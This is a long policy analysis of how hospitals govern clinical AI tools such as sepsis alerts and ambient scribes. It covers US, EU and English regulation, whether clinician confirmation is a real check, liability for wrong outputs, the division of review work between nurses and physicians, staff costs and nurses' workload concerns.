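The FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published in August 2026, is useful to hospitals because its risk framework resembles the levels of permission. According to Mondaq, one axis runs from information that doesn't direct an action, to information that does, to action under a clinician's supervision, to fully autonomous action. The other axis is the harm from relying on a wrong output. The paper is not guidance or a policy proposal,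 and comments closed on 19 October.

The second axis matters because autonomy alone is a poor measure of danger. In the paper's example, autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than autonomously starting orders for clot-dissolving drugs in a stroke. Software that passes an unanswered alert to the charge nurse acts alone but can do little damage. A drafted antibiotic order needs a signature, yet it can kill a patient with a severe allergy if the prescriber signs without checking it.

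Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a regulatory consultancy, lists human checkpoints before irreversible actions among the software abilities that the FDA might test. It also reports that adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an output less directive. By the same logic, printing "for clinician review" in small type under a recommended dose would not turn the recommendation into a suggestion.

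It is still unclear whether scribes are medical devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not explain which generative functions count as devices, and that formal policy may be months or years away. The FDA does plan to prioritise guidance on AI in its 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026). In July 2026 it also asked for comments on how exempt software affects patient safety, including through alert fatigue (Mondaq, *Drawing The Device Line*, 2026), so exemption from device rules is not evidence that a tool is safe.

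### Federal transparency rules for health records

A clinician can judge an alert better with some knowledge of how its developers built it. From the end of 2024, ONC's HTI-1 rule required developers of certified EHR software to provide this information, which it calls "source attributes". The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from the health technology association HIMSS, lists the tool's intended use, uses outside its scope, and descriptions of the training and test data. In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), ONC encouraged clinicians to ask their leaders and EHR developers to show them the source attributes.

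Less than two years later, ONC decided to drop the requirement. Its HTI-5 rule, published in October 2026, takes effect on 28 December. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that the rule removes the duties to provide source attributes and to manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. The article does not list the requirement that only users in certain roles may configure decision support as one of those removed.

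ONC's reason is weaker than it looks because a governance committee can use information about training data before buying a model, even if a ward nurse has no time to read it during an alert. A single committee member who reads it can protect thousands of patients. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to leave the decision support criterion unchanged.

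Developers who want to stay outside the FDA's device rules still have to let clinicians review the basis of their tools' recommendations. Beyond that, hospitals will depend more on their contracts. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports commenters' concern that vendors could sell removed functions back as premium features, and advises providers to review their agreements. A hospital renewing its EHR contract can ask for the old source attributes by name and for notice whenever they change. A small hospital has less bargaining power and may have to rely on what larger customers obtain.

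A separate federal rule bans discrimination in patient care decision support tools, and it applies to hospitals as well as developers. A hospital that loses access to a description of the training data will find it harder to know which patient groups to check.

### Joint Commission guidance and state laws

The Joint Commission accredits most American hospitals. In September 2025, it and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance covers governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. The two organisations said playbooks and a voluntary certification would follow.

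The guidance does not bind hospitals, and the certification was planned as an optional addition to accreditation. But if a hospital never monitored its sepsis model and a patient was harmed, the patient's lawyer could use the guidance to argue in court that a careful hospital would have monitored it.

State laws do bind hospitals and clinicians, but each covers a narrow part of the problem:

- **Texas** allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations based on a patient's record, if they stay within their licence and review all records created with AI. They also have to tell patients about it. The law, SB 1188, dates from 2025.
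- **California** requires a notice on messages to patients that contain clinical information and come from generative AI, with instructions for reaching a person. Under AB 3030, no notice is necessary if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message.
- **Oregon** prohibits non-human entities, including AI agents, from using nursing titles such as "registered nurse". The 2025 law, HB 2748, restricts the name and not what the software may do.
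- **California** also has a wider law on titles, AB 489, which bars AI products from using terms or phrases that falsely imply that a licensed professional is providing the care.
- **Illinois** prohibits AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy. Its 2025 law is the closest of these to a ban on replacing clinical judgement, but it doesn't cover a sepsis alert on a hospital ward.

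California's exemption for reviewed messages gives hospitals a reason to require review, but it also removes a notice that might have made patients read more carefully. In the simulation with planted errors, most physicians sent unsafe replies after reviewing them. Such a reply would reach a California patient without the notice because a clinician had "read and reviewed" it.

### How England and the European Union differ

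NHS England's April 2025 guidance on ambient scribes is stricter than the American approach. NHS England considers a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation likely to be a medical device, and expects such products to have at least class I registration with the British regulator. The supplier and the organisation using the product must each complete a clinical safety assessment. Before staff use the scribe, an NHS hospital therefore has to identify hazards, such as an allergy missing from the summary, and record how it will control them. American hospitals have no equivalent national requirement.

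Class I status gives limited assurance, because manufacturers of most class I devices declare their own compliance. The hospital's own safety assessment is probably more valuable, because it makes a named clinical safety officer responsible for asking what could go wrong there.

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include emergency patient triage systems and AI in medical devices that need an outside conformity assessment. An ordinary scribe may fall outside both groups. The Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. European hospitals can therefore buy triage tools in 2026 that don't yet have to meet the high-risk duties, although medical device law already applies to many of them.

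The Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its outputs and stop it. Hospitals and other users will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A nurse whose protocol requires fluids after every sepsis alert would not have that authority, even if the software had an override button.

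### Is confirmation a real limit or a formality?

Many hospitals consider a sepsis alert safe because a nurse or physician makes the final decision. The FDA, however, regulates the same alert as a device because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to check its basis properly, and its guidance warns that urgency worsens automation bias. The evidence on missed errors supports the FDA's concern.

This doesn't make confirmation worthless. A prescriber who has to sign an antibiotic order may recognise the patient's name and remember her allergy. But the protection depends on four things that a hospital can check:

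- The clinician can see the evidence, such as the transcript or the vital signs behind the score.
- The clinician has time to look at it.
- Disagreeing takes about as little effort as agreeing. If "accept" needs one click and "reject" needs a written reason and a phone call, tired staff will accept more often.
- Nobody penalises a clinician for a reasonable refusal.

A hospital can also measure whether a nurse's confirmation changes anything. Suppose that in a silent trial, nurses and a triage tool disagree about 150 of 1,000 patients. Once the hospital shows nurses the tool's suggestion before they choose, they disagree with it for only 20. If the patients and the software are similar in both periods, the nurses have given up about 130 disagreements. Some of those changes may be improvements, so reviewers need to check what happened to such patients. If nurses had been right about half of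 them, the display is leading nurses to abandon correct decisions, and the nurse's confirmation is a formality for those patients.

Batch signing is another warning sign. A physician at the end of a shift may have 30 protocol orders waiting and a button that signs them all. If the physician uses it, the record will contain 30 separate authentications made in one second. The hospital can disable the button for orders that began with an AI tool, but that won't help if the physician has no time to read them individually.

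Where a clinician's confirmation is a weak check, the hospital has to limit what the tool can do. It can leave the most dangerous drugs out of a protocol, cap the dose that software can prepare, or require a second person for an irreversible step. Software can enforce these rules at any hour. The rules will sometimes delay treatment for a patient who needs an exception, so clinicians need a fast way to order it themselves.

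### Who is liable when a confirmed output is wrong?

Suppose the emergency physician signs a draft that lists 50 mg of metoprolol instead of 25 mg, a colleague orders the higher dose from the note, and the patient faints and breaks a hip. In American malpractice cases, courts generally judge each clinician against what a reasonably careful peer would have done. The physician who signed the draft is the most obvious defendant. Blaming the software is a poor defence, because the physician approved the text by signing it. The colleague may share the blame for ordering the drug without checking the medication list.

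The hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, although in many American hospitals the physicians are independent contractors, which complicates the claim. The hospital can also be negligent itself, for example if it did nothing after learning from an audit that the scribe often doubled doses, or if it scheduled so many patients that nobody could have read the notes.

A claim against the vendor is harder to win. The patient has no contract with the vendor, and American courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product under product liability law. The vendor will also argue that the physician's review was the last chance to prevent the harm. The vendor's contract with the hospital may limit what it has to pay or make the hospital responsible for checking every output. Required sign-off therefore protects the vendor from liability even when it does little to protect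 the patient.

A clinician can be liable for following an alert or for dismissing it. A physician who gives fluids to a dialysis patient because of an alert may be negligent, and so may one who dismisses a correct alert without examining the patient. A court would ask whether the decision was reasonable given what the physician knew, not whether it matched the software. Writing a short entry such as "alert reviewed, patient examined, on dialysis, no fluids" is good care and provides useful evidence.

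Protocols move part of the responsibility to the people who approve them. If a nurse correctly follows a protocol that omits kidney failure, the better claim is against the hospital that approved it. If the protocol told the nurse to check for dialysis and she did not, the claim against her and her employer is stronger. The hospital therefore needs to keep each version of the protocol, the threshold and the model so that people can later establish which rules applied at the time.

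The EHR's activity log will often be central evidence. If it shows that one physician signed drafts too quickly to have read them, that suggests the physician was negligent. The same pattern for every physician in the department over six months suggests that the hospital knew, or should have known, that physicians were not doing the review it required.

Patients in the EU may find it easier to sue the vendor. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person still has to prove a defect, the harm and the link between them, but courts can presume some of these when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. In England, NHS organisations may still be liable for claims arising from the use of AI scribes, according to NHS England's guidance. A hospital can ask the supplier for an indemnity,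 but the patient can still sue the hospital.

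## Which oversight tasks fall to nurses and which to physicians?

A hospital that requires a clinician to confirm an AI output has to decide which clinician. The choice depends partly on scope of practice, the acts that a professional licence permits. If an alert suggests that a patient needs an antibiotic, a registered nurse can examine the patient but can't prescribe the drug. But much oversight work, such as reading old charts to find missed cases of sepsis, isn't treatment, so licensing law leaves hospitals largely free to assign it to whoever does it best.

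### What each licence permits

Each American state has a nurse practice act, which defines nursing, and a board that enforces it. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing publishes a model act that states can adapt (NCSBN, 2021). Under the model act, registered nurses assess patients, plan and evaluate nursing care, and carry out treatment that authorised practitioners order.

The Washington State Board of Nursing's *What is the registered nurse’s role in performing nursing assessment* defines a comprehensive assessment as collecting, analysing and synthesising patient data. An alerting model does some of this work. Under the model act, however, a nurse can delegate a task only to a competent person who "verbally accepts the responsibility". Software doesn't qualify, so a nurse who relies on a risk score is still responsible for the assessment.

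Physicians diagnose illness and prescribe treatment. The Texas Board of Nursing's *Registered Nurse Scope of Practice* explicitly excludes both from registered nursing. In the NCSBN model, RNs establish "patient diagnoses", but these are probably nursing diagnoses, such as a high risk of falling, which describe the care a patient needs.

Under the NCSBN model, nurse practitioners can diagnose and prescribe on their own licence. About half the states allow this without a physician's supervision, and the others require supervision or collaboration. Physician assistants usually work under an agreement with a physician, whose terms also vary by state. A nurse practitioner may therefore be able to approve an AI-drafted treatment plan alone in one state but need a physician's involvement in another.

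California has an unusually clear account of how nursing and medicine overlap. California Board of Registered Nursing's *An Explanation of the Scope of RN Practice Including Standardized Procedures* (1995) divides nurses' work into three types. After a sepsis alert for the 71-year-old patient with pneumonia, they might look like this:

- **Independent:** the nurse examines her, decides that her breathing and confusion are abnormal, and calls the physician or starts emergency procedures. None of this requires an order.
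- **Dependent:** the nurse gives an antibiotic that the physician has ordered.
- **Interdependent:** the nurse starts intravenous fluids under a "standardized procedure", a written protocol that nurses, physicians and administrators at the hospital have developed together.

A California nurse generally needs a standardized procedure for any task that is not yet accepted nursing practice and involves diagnosing, prescribing or cutting into tissue. The procedure must specify when nurses may act, what training they need, and when they must contact the physician immediately. It must also include a method for evaluating each nurse's competence, both initially and over time. The state nursing board considers it gross negligence to perform such a task without the necessary competence, and can discipline nurses who do. A hospital that lets an alert start a fluid protocol should therefore train nurses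 to interpret the alert as well as to give the fluids.

California hospitals also cannot have an aide confirm AI-drafted assessments. *Business and Professions Code section 2725.3*, as reproduced by Public.Law, prohibits hospitals from using unlicensed staff in place of an RN to assess a patient's condition.

Few laws deal directly with AI and nurses' authority. In *Regulating at the AI frontier*, Galatzan, Johnson and colleagues (2025) reviewed state legislation up to 31 March 2025 and found bills to protect nurses' scope of practice or autonomy in five states, none of which had been enacted. Minnesota's bill would prohibit hospitals from using technology that limits a bedside nurse's independent judgement. The Oregon and California bills have since become law, but they protect only professional titles. Nurse practice acts therefore still largely determine what a nurse may do with an AI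 output.

According to the College of Nurses of Ontario's *Can Nurses Use Artificial Intelligence Tools to Document Client Care?*, nurses in the Canadian province have been accountable since February 2026 for any AI-generated text they enter in the record. They must verify that the text reflects their own assessment, and may use only tools their employer has approved.

### Dividing the review work

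Reviewers can check whether a draft matches its source or whether it is clinically correct. Nurses can check much of a physician's note against its source without exceeding their licence. For example, if a draft changes a physician's "probably viral" to "viral infection", an RN can report the difference without making a diagnosis. Deciding whether the infection was viral is a medical judgement.

First-hand knowledge also matters. Only the nurse who looked at a patient's heels can confirm that the left one was red, even if a physician has more training. For alerts, the people who answer them know best how much work they create. Putting these considerations together gives a reasonable starting point for a hospital's policy:

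| What needs checking | Who leads | When the other profession joins |
|---|---|---|
| Flowsheet entries and nursing notes | The RN who examined the patient, or another RN in an audit | A physician's findings contradict the entry |
| Triage levels | Experienced triage RNs | Reviewers disagree about whether the patient's decline was foreseeable |
| Alert workload | The RNs who answer the alerts | Alerts lead to many calls to physicians |
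| First reading of charts and notes in an audit | RNs trained in the written rule | The rule doesn't settle the case |
| Diagnoses and treatment plans | Physicians, or nurse practitioners and physician assistants within their authority | A nurse notices that the plan doesn't suit the patient |
| Disputed outcome labels, such as whether a patient had sepsis | Physicians who did not treat the patient | The timing depends on what nurses observed |
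| Alert thresholds and protocols | RNs and physicians together, with pharmacists for drugs | From the start |

Current practice supports several of these assignments. The American Hospital Association's *AI Advances to Reduce Burden on Nurses Get a Fresh Look* describes a pilot of Epic's nursing scribe in which the nurse reviews the drafted values on a phone and then files them. At Duke, rapid response nurses screened the sepsis alerts before contacting physicians. Brad Goettl of the American Nurses Enterprise told Hagland that a hospital redesigning its emergency department needs a triage nurse as well as a nurse informaticist. The informaticist may know how an alert travels through the EHR but not be an expert in triage.

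The table mostly assigns outputs to the profession that produces or signs them, which is a weakness because the other profession may depend on them more. A surgeon can verify that a summary of an operation is accurate, but the intensive care nurse who receives the patient knows whether it is clear enough to use. Both should therefore review samples of these summaries.

Nurses also notice errors in treatment plans. When Adam Hart refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient after a sepsis alert, he was questioning treatment, which the table assigns to physicians. Nurses are expected to question orders that look unsafe, and a division of review work shouldn't discourage them. Physicians should likewise tell nurses about possible errors in nursing entries, such as a flowsheet rate of 20 breaths a minute when the physician counts 28.

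A sensible rule is that anyone can report an error, but the clinician responsible for the entry or order corrects it. If a nurse notices that a physician's AI-drafted note omits a penicillin reaction, hospitals commonly let her add the allergy to the chart's allergy list. She can't correct the signed note herself, so the hospital needs a quick way to send it back to the physician.

Labeling outcomes can also require both nurses and physicians. Whether a patient had sepsis is a medical question, but the nursing record may show most clearly when her condition changed. Suppose the physician's first note about sepsis is from 9:00 p.m., while the flowsheet shows confusion and fast breathing from 6:30 p.m. A physician who reads only the medical notes will date the onset too late and overestimate how much early warning the alerting model gave. An RN can assemble the timeline, and a physician can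 then decide the doubtful cases.

### Nurses and physicians as reviewers

A study at Children's Health in Dallas shows what nurses can contribute as reviewers and where their judgement may not be enough. In 2026, surgeons there began using an AI tool to summarise their notes for the nurses who receive children in intensive care after operations. Nurse researchers then evaluated 117 summaries on the same nine qualities as the PDQI-9, the scale for rating whole notes (Hagland, 2026, *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test*, reporting from a conference talk).

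The AI summaries scored higher than the surgeons' own on seven of the nine criteria, all except accuracy and being up to date. Lindsey Patto, one of the study's leaders, said the AI version replaces abbreviations with plain English but takes longer to read, and that parts of it can make a nurse pause and wonder whether the surgeon really meant that.

This is good evidence that nurses found the AI summaries easier to use, but weak evidence about whether the summaries were safe, because the two exceptions are the qualities that matter most for safety. A nurse who has not seen the operation may also be unable to recognise a fluent but false sentence about it. The raters could probably tell which summaries came from the AI because it wrote out the abbreviations, and this may have influenced their scores. Hagland's article does not include the number of raters or how well they agreed, and the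 study did not measure patient outcomes.

The Dallas study relied on nurses' ratings, while physicians found the errors in the audits at UC Davis and MedStar. These studies used different texts and methods, and none compared the two groups directly, so they don't show whether nurses or physicians are better at finding errors.

To compare RNs and physicians directly, researchers would give both groups the same drafts, sources and written instructions. The instructions matter because changing them greatly altered the results in the audit of three commercial scribes. Researchers could plant errors in some drafts, then record how many each group found, how many correct statements it wrongly flagged and how often its members agreed with each other.

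They should also check whether the groups find the same errors. Suppose each group finds 70 of 100 planted errors. If both miss the same 30, adding a physician to a nurse's review finds nothing new. If the groups' misses are independent, the two together would catch about 91 (100 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.3)). Nurses might be better at noticing wrong drug times and missing care instructions, and physicians at noticing a diagnosis that doesn't follow from the findings. In that case, a nurse and a physician would catch more errors than two physicians, and would cost less.

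### What the review costs in staff time

The following figures are illustrative. A hospital produces 50,000 AI-drafted notes a month and audits 1% of them. At ten minutes each, these 500 audits take about 83 hours a month, roughly half a full-time post. The hospital's alerting models also produce 30 alerts a day. Each alert takes a nurse ten minutes, for a total of five nurse-hours a day.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put median pay in May 2024 at $93,600 a year for registered nurses (RNs) and at least $239,200 for physicians and surgeons. Over 2,080 paid hours, that is $45 an hour for an RN and at least $115 for a physician.

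| Work | Hours a year | Cost at RN pay | Cost at physician pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing 500 notes a month | 1,000 | $45,000 | At least $115,000 |
| Answering 30 alerts a day | 1,825 | About $82,000 | At least $210,000 |

These figures exclude benefits, training and management. They also assume that checking a note against its transcript takes ten minutes. If the notes are long and each takes 20 minutes, the audit costs twice as much.

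Having RNs do the first reading saves money even if a physician reads every doubtful note. Suppose RNs read all 6,000 sampled notes a year and pass 15% of them to a physician, who spends ten minutes on each. This costs about $62,000, compared with $115,000 if a physician reads all the notes. To find out what the nurses miss, the physician should also read a random 5% of the notes they cleared, which adds about $5,000.

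Answering alerts is harder to cover with a new post because alerts arrive at all hours. Thirty a day across the hospital is one every 48 minutes on average, so the five hours mostly come out of ward nurses' time for other patients. If nurses call a physician about ten of the 30 alerts and each call takes the physician ten minutes, that adds roughly 610 physician-hours a year, worth about $70,000, which a hospital will miss if it counts only nursing time.

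Whether a second review is worth its cost depends on how many more errors it catches. Suppose 25 of the 500 notes in a month contain a serious error. The first reader finds 15, and a second reader finds six of the remaining ten. The second review takes another 83 hours, or about 14 hours for each additional error found. That costs roughly $625 per error if an RN does it and $1,600 if a physician does.

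A second reading finds many more errors per hour if the hospital selects the notes most likely to contain them. If 100 of the 500 notes involve new medicines or allergies and contain 15 of the 25 errors, the same two readers would together find about 12 or 13 of those 15. The second reading would take 17 hours and find between three and four errors that the first reader missed, or less than five hours per additional error. If the hospital only wants to estimate its error rate, a second reader can check a random sample of about 100 notes to show how much the first reader misses.

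Joint review is easiest to justify for thresholds and protocols, because one decision affects every later patient. A one-hour meeting of two nurses and two physicians costs about $320 in pay. In the earlier example, lowering the hospital's alert threshold added 120 false alerts per 1,000 patients. At ten minutes each, these take 20 nurse-hours, or $900. A meeting that prevents one badly chosen threshold therefore soon pays for itself. The nurses can also point out when a lower threshold would create more alerts than their ward can answer.

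### Do the tools save nurses work or add to it?

Many nurses say AI tools take up more of their time, although hospitals buy many of these tools to save staff time. When Black Book Research polled 202 nurses in August 2026, 63% said AI tools had added new tasks without removing old ones, according to TechTarget. In the same poll, 55% said they spent more time validating or correcting AI outputs, 57% said they had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, and only 38% felt safe overriding AI.

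These percentages are uncertain. Even if Black Book had chosen the nurses at random, the 38% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the true figure could be from 31% to 45%. TechTarget reports no sampling method, and nurses with complaints about AI may have been more willing to answer. The poll also relied on nurses' own estimates of their workload, which can differ greatly from what an observer would record.

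Larger surveys had broadly similar results. Incredible Health's *Annual State of Nursing Report* (2026), which surveyed 2,240 American nurses, found that almost half of those who used AI saved little or no time. In another 2026 survey, *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, 22% of nurses trusted AI tools to support safe care and 39% were unsure. Only 19% thought nurses had a real say in choosing the tools.

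On the other hand, observers in German long-term care found that nurses spent 15 fewer minutes per shift on documentation after they began dictating. Both findings can be right, because one nurse may use several tools. If a scribe saves her 20 minutes and a new alerting model sends her three false alarms that take ten minutes each, she loses ten minutes overall. A hospital should therefore measure the total effect on a shift, as well as the time each product saves.

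In the Black Book poll, about 65% of the nurses felt that at least one AI system was watching or tracking them, and 52% said they had changed when they documented care or the order in which they gave it to avoid negative flags. If that is common, it could make models such as CONCERN less accurate, because they infer a nurse's worry from the timing of entries. A third of the nurses also said they were less willing to report a near miss, and hospitals need those reports to find errors that audits don't catch. Using edit rates and overrides to evaluate individual nurses could therefore make both documentation times and near-miss reports less reliable.

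### Who should have the final decision?

The American Nurses Association wants nurses to lead the governance of AI in nursing. In April 2026, it convened a think tank of nursing leaders from practice, education, research, regulation, industry and policy. The think tank's report listed significant risks, including overreliance on AI, unclear liability, algorithmic bias, extra mental burden from poorly implemented tools and a lack of nursing-specific standards. It called for nurse-led guardrails, a practical playbook, better AI education, more policy advocacy and closer work with other sectors.

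*ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (Pennic, 2026) summarises one of the report's principles as making nurses the final authority in all care decisions. Taken literally, this conflicts with nurse practice acts, since an RN can't decide alone to prescribe an antibiotic. A more defensible version is that an AI tool should never overrule a nurse on matters within her licence, such as whether a patient looks worse. She should also be able to pause a treatment she considers unsafe until a prescriber has reviewed it.

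Giving nurses final authority also makes it easier for the hospital and the developer to blame them when an AI output harms a patient. Pennic reports the think tank's concern that nobody has clearly divided liability among the nurse, the hospital and the developer, which could put nurses' licences at risk. Black Book Research's *Nurses Week Report* (2026), a separate survey of 118 nurse managers, found support for AI documentation provided it preserves nurses' control and does not shift legal risk to bedside staff. Hospitals can meet both conditions only if nurses have enough time to check the drafts they approve.

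Galatzan and colleagues report that the American Medical Association's AI policy also emphasises human oversight, along with transparency and education for clinicians, but this doesn't settle which profession should decide. The AMA has long campaigned against letting nurse practitioners practise without physicians' supervision, so it is unlikely to accept the ANA's broadest claim. The disagreement may matter less for an ordinary sepsis alert, because the nurse has to examine the patient and a prescriber has to order the antibiotic.

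National Nurses United (NNU), a union that claims more than 225,000 members, is more sceptical of the tools themselves. According to Mills Rodrigo in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, the union wants hospitals to hire more nurses and supports federal limits on how many patients each nurse may have. The American Nurses Association partly agrees. Its 2025 committee report recommended rejecting any AI use that undermines safe staffing or justifies a reduced human presence.

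The AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, made a related case in November 2026 in *AI Comes for Nursing*. Wells and Park (2026) argue that technical benchmarks are too narrow a test because AI also changes what nurses do and who has power over them. They draw on eight focus groups with 16 RNs in six states and a workshop with about 60 nurses. The Mexican newspaper El Financiero reports that all participants belonged to NNU (*IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos*, 2026).

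Several complaints concerned Timpani, scheduling software that HCA Healthcare uses at more than 130 of its hospitals. Nurses said that they were scheduled for six consecutive shifts, that their requests for days off were ignored, and that one intensive care shift was badly understaffed. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri said nobody at his facility could change the published schedule. HCA replied that nurse leaders can change or override schedules when patients' needs require it, and that nurses get 98% of their shift preferences. It also objected that comments from 16 union-affiliated people were not a reasonable measure of the tool's impact.

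HCA is right that the study can't show how common these experiences are, as the study's researchers acknowledge. But focus groups with 16 nurses are enough to identify problems that a hospital should look for. The two accounts of the schedule could both be true if nurse leaders have the authority to change it but staff don't know whom to ask. The same could happen with a sepsis protocol that formally allows overrides. The 98% figure doesn't answer the complaint, because a nurse could get nearly all of her preferences and still work a dangerous stretch of shifts.

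Another participant, a nurse in Nevada, said his hospital had replaced sitters, who each watched one patient at risk of falling, with a remote worker who monitors several patients at five facilities. When the remote worker sees a patient trying to get up, someone on the ward still has to go to the room. A hospital may count the sitters' wages as a saving without counting the extra interruptions for nurses.

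Nurses have also raised fears about jobs in labour disputes. Automation was among the concerns of about 15,000 New York nurses who went on strike in early 2026, according to Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them*. Twelve of the nurses at Montefiore Hospitals worked in utilization review, checking whether patients needed care and whether insurance covered it. When they returned to work in February, they had to use Datavant, a tool that shortens the process of sending patient information to insurers. The hospital laid off all 12 in July.

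The nurses believe AI replaced them, and Montefiore denies it. A spokesperson called Datavant's tools nonclinical and said they help with paperwork. The timing fits the nurses' account but doesn't prove it, since hospitals also cut administrative posts for other reasons. Either way, utilization review nurses spend their days reading charts, and a first-pass audit requires much the same skill. A hospital that saves time on insurance paperwork could give such nurses the half-time post in the earlier example.

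A union contract could make some of these demands enforceable. For example, it could require notice before a new tool reaches a ward, give nurses a say in the alert threshold, and protect them from discipline for reasonable overrides. It could also include the five hours a day of alert work in the staffing plan, so the hospital has to add nursing time or reduce alerts. Without a union, nurses can propose the same terms through the governance committee, but they have no grievance procedure if the hospital ignores them.
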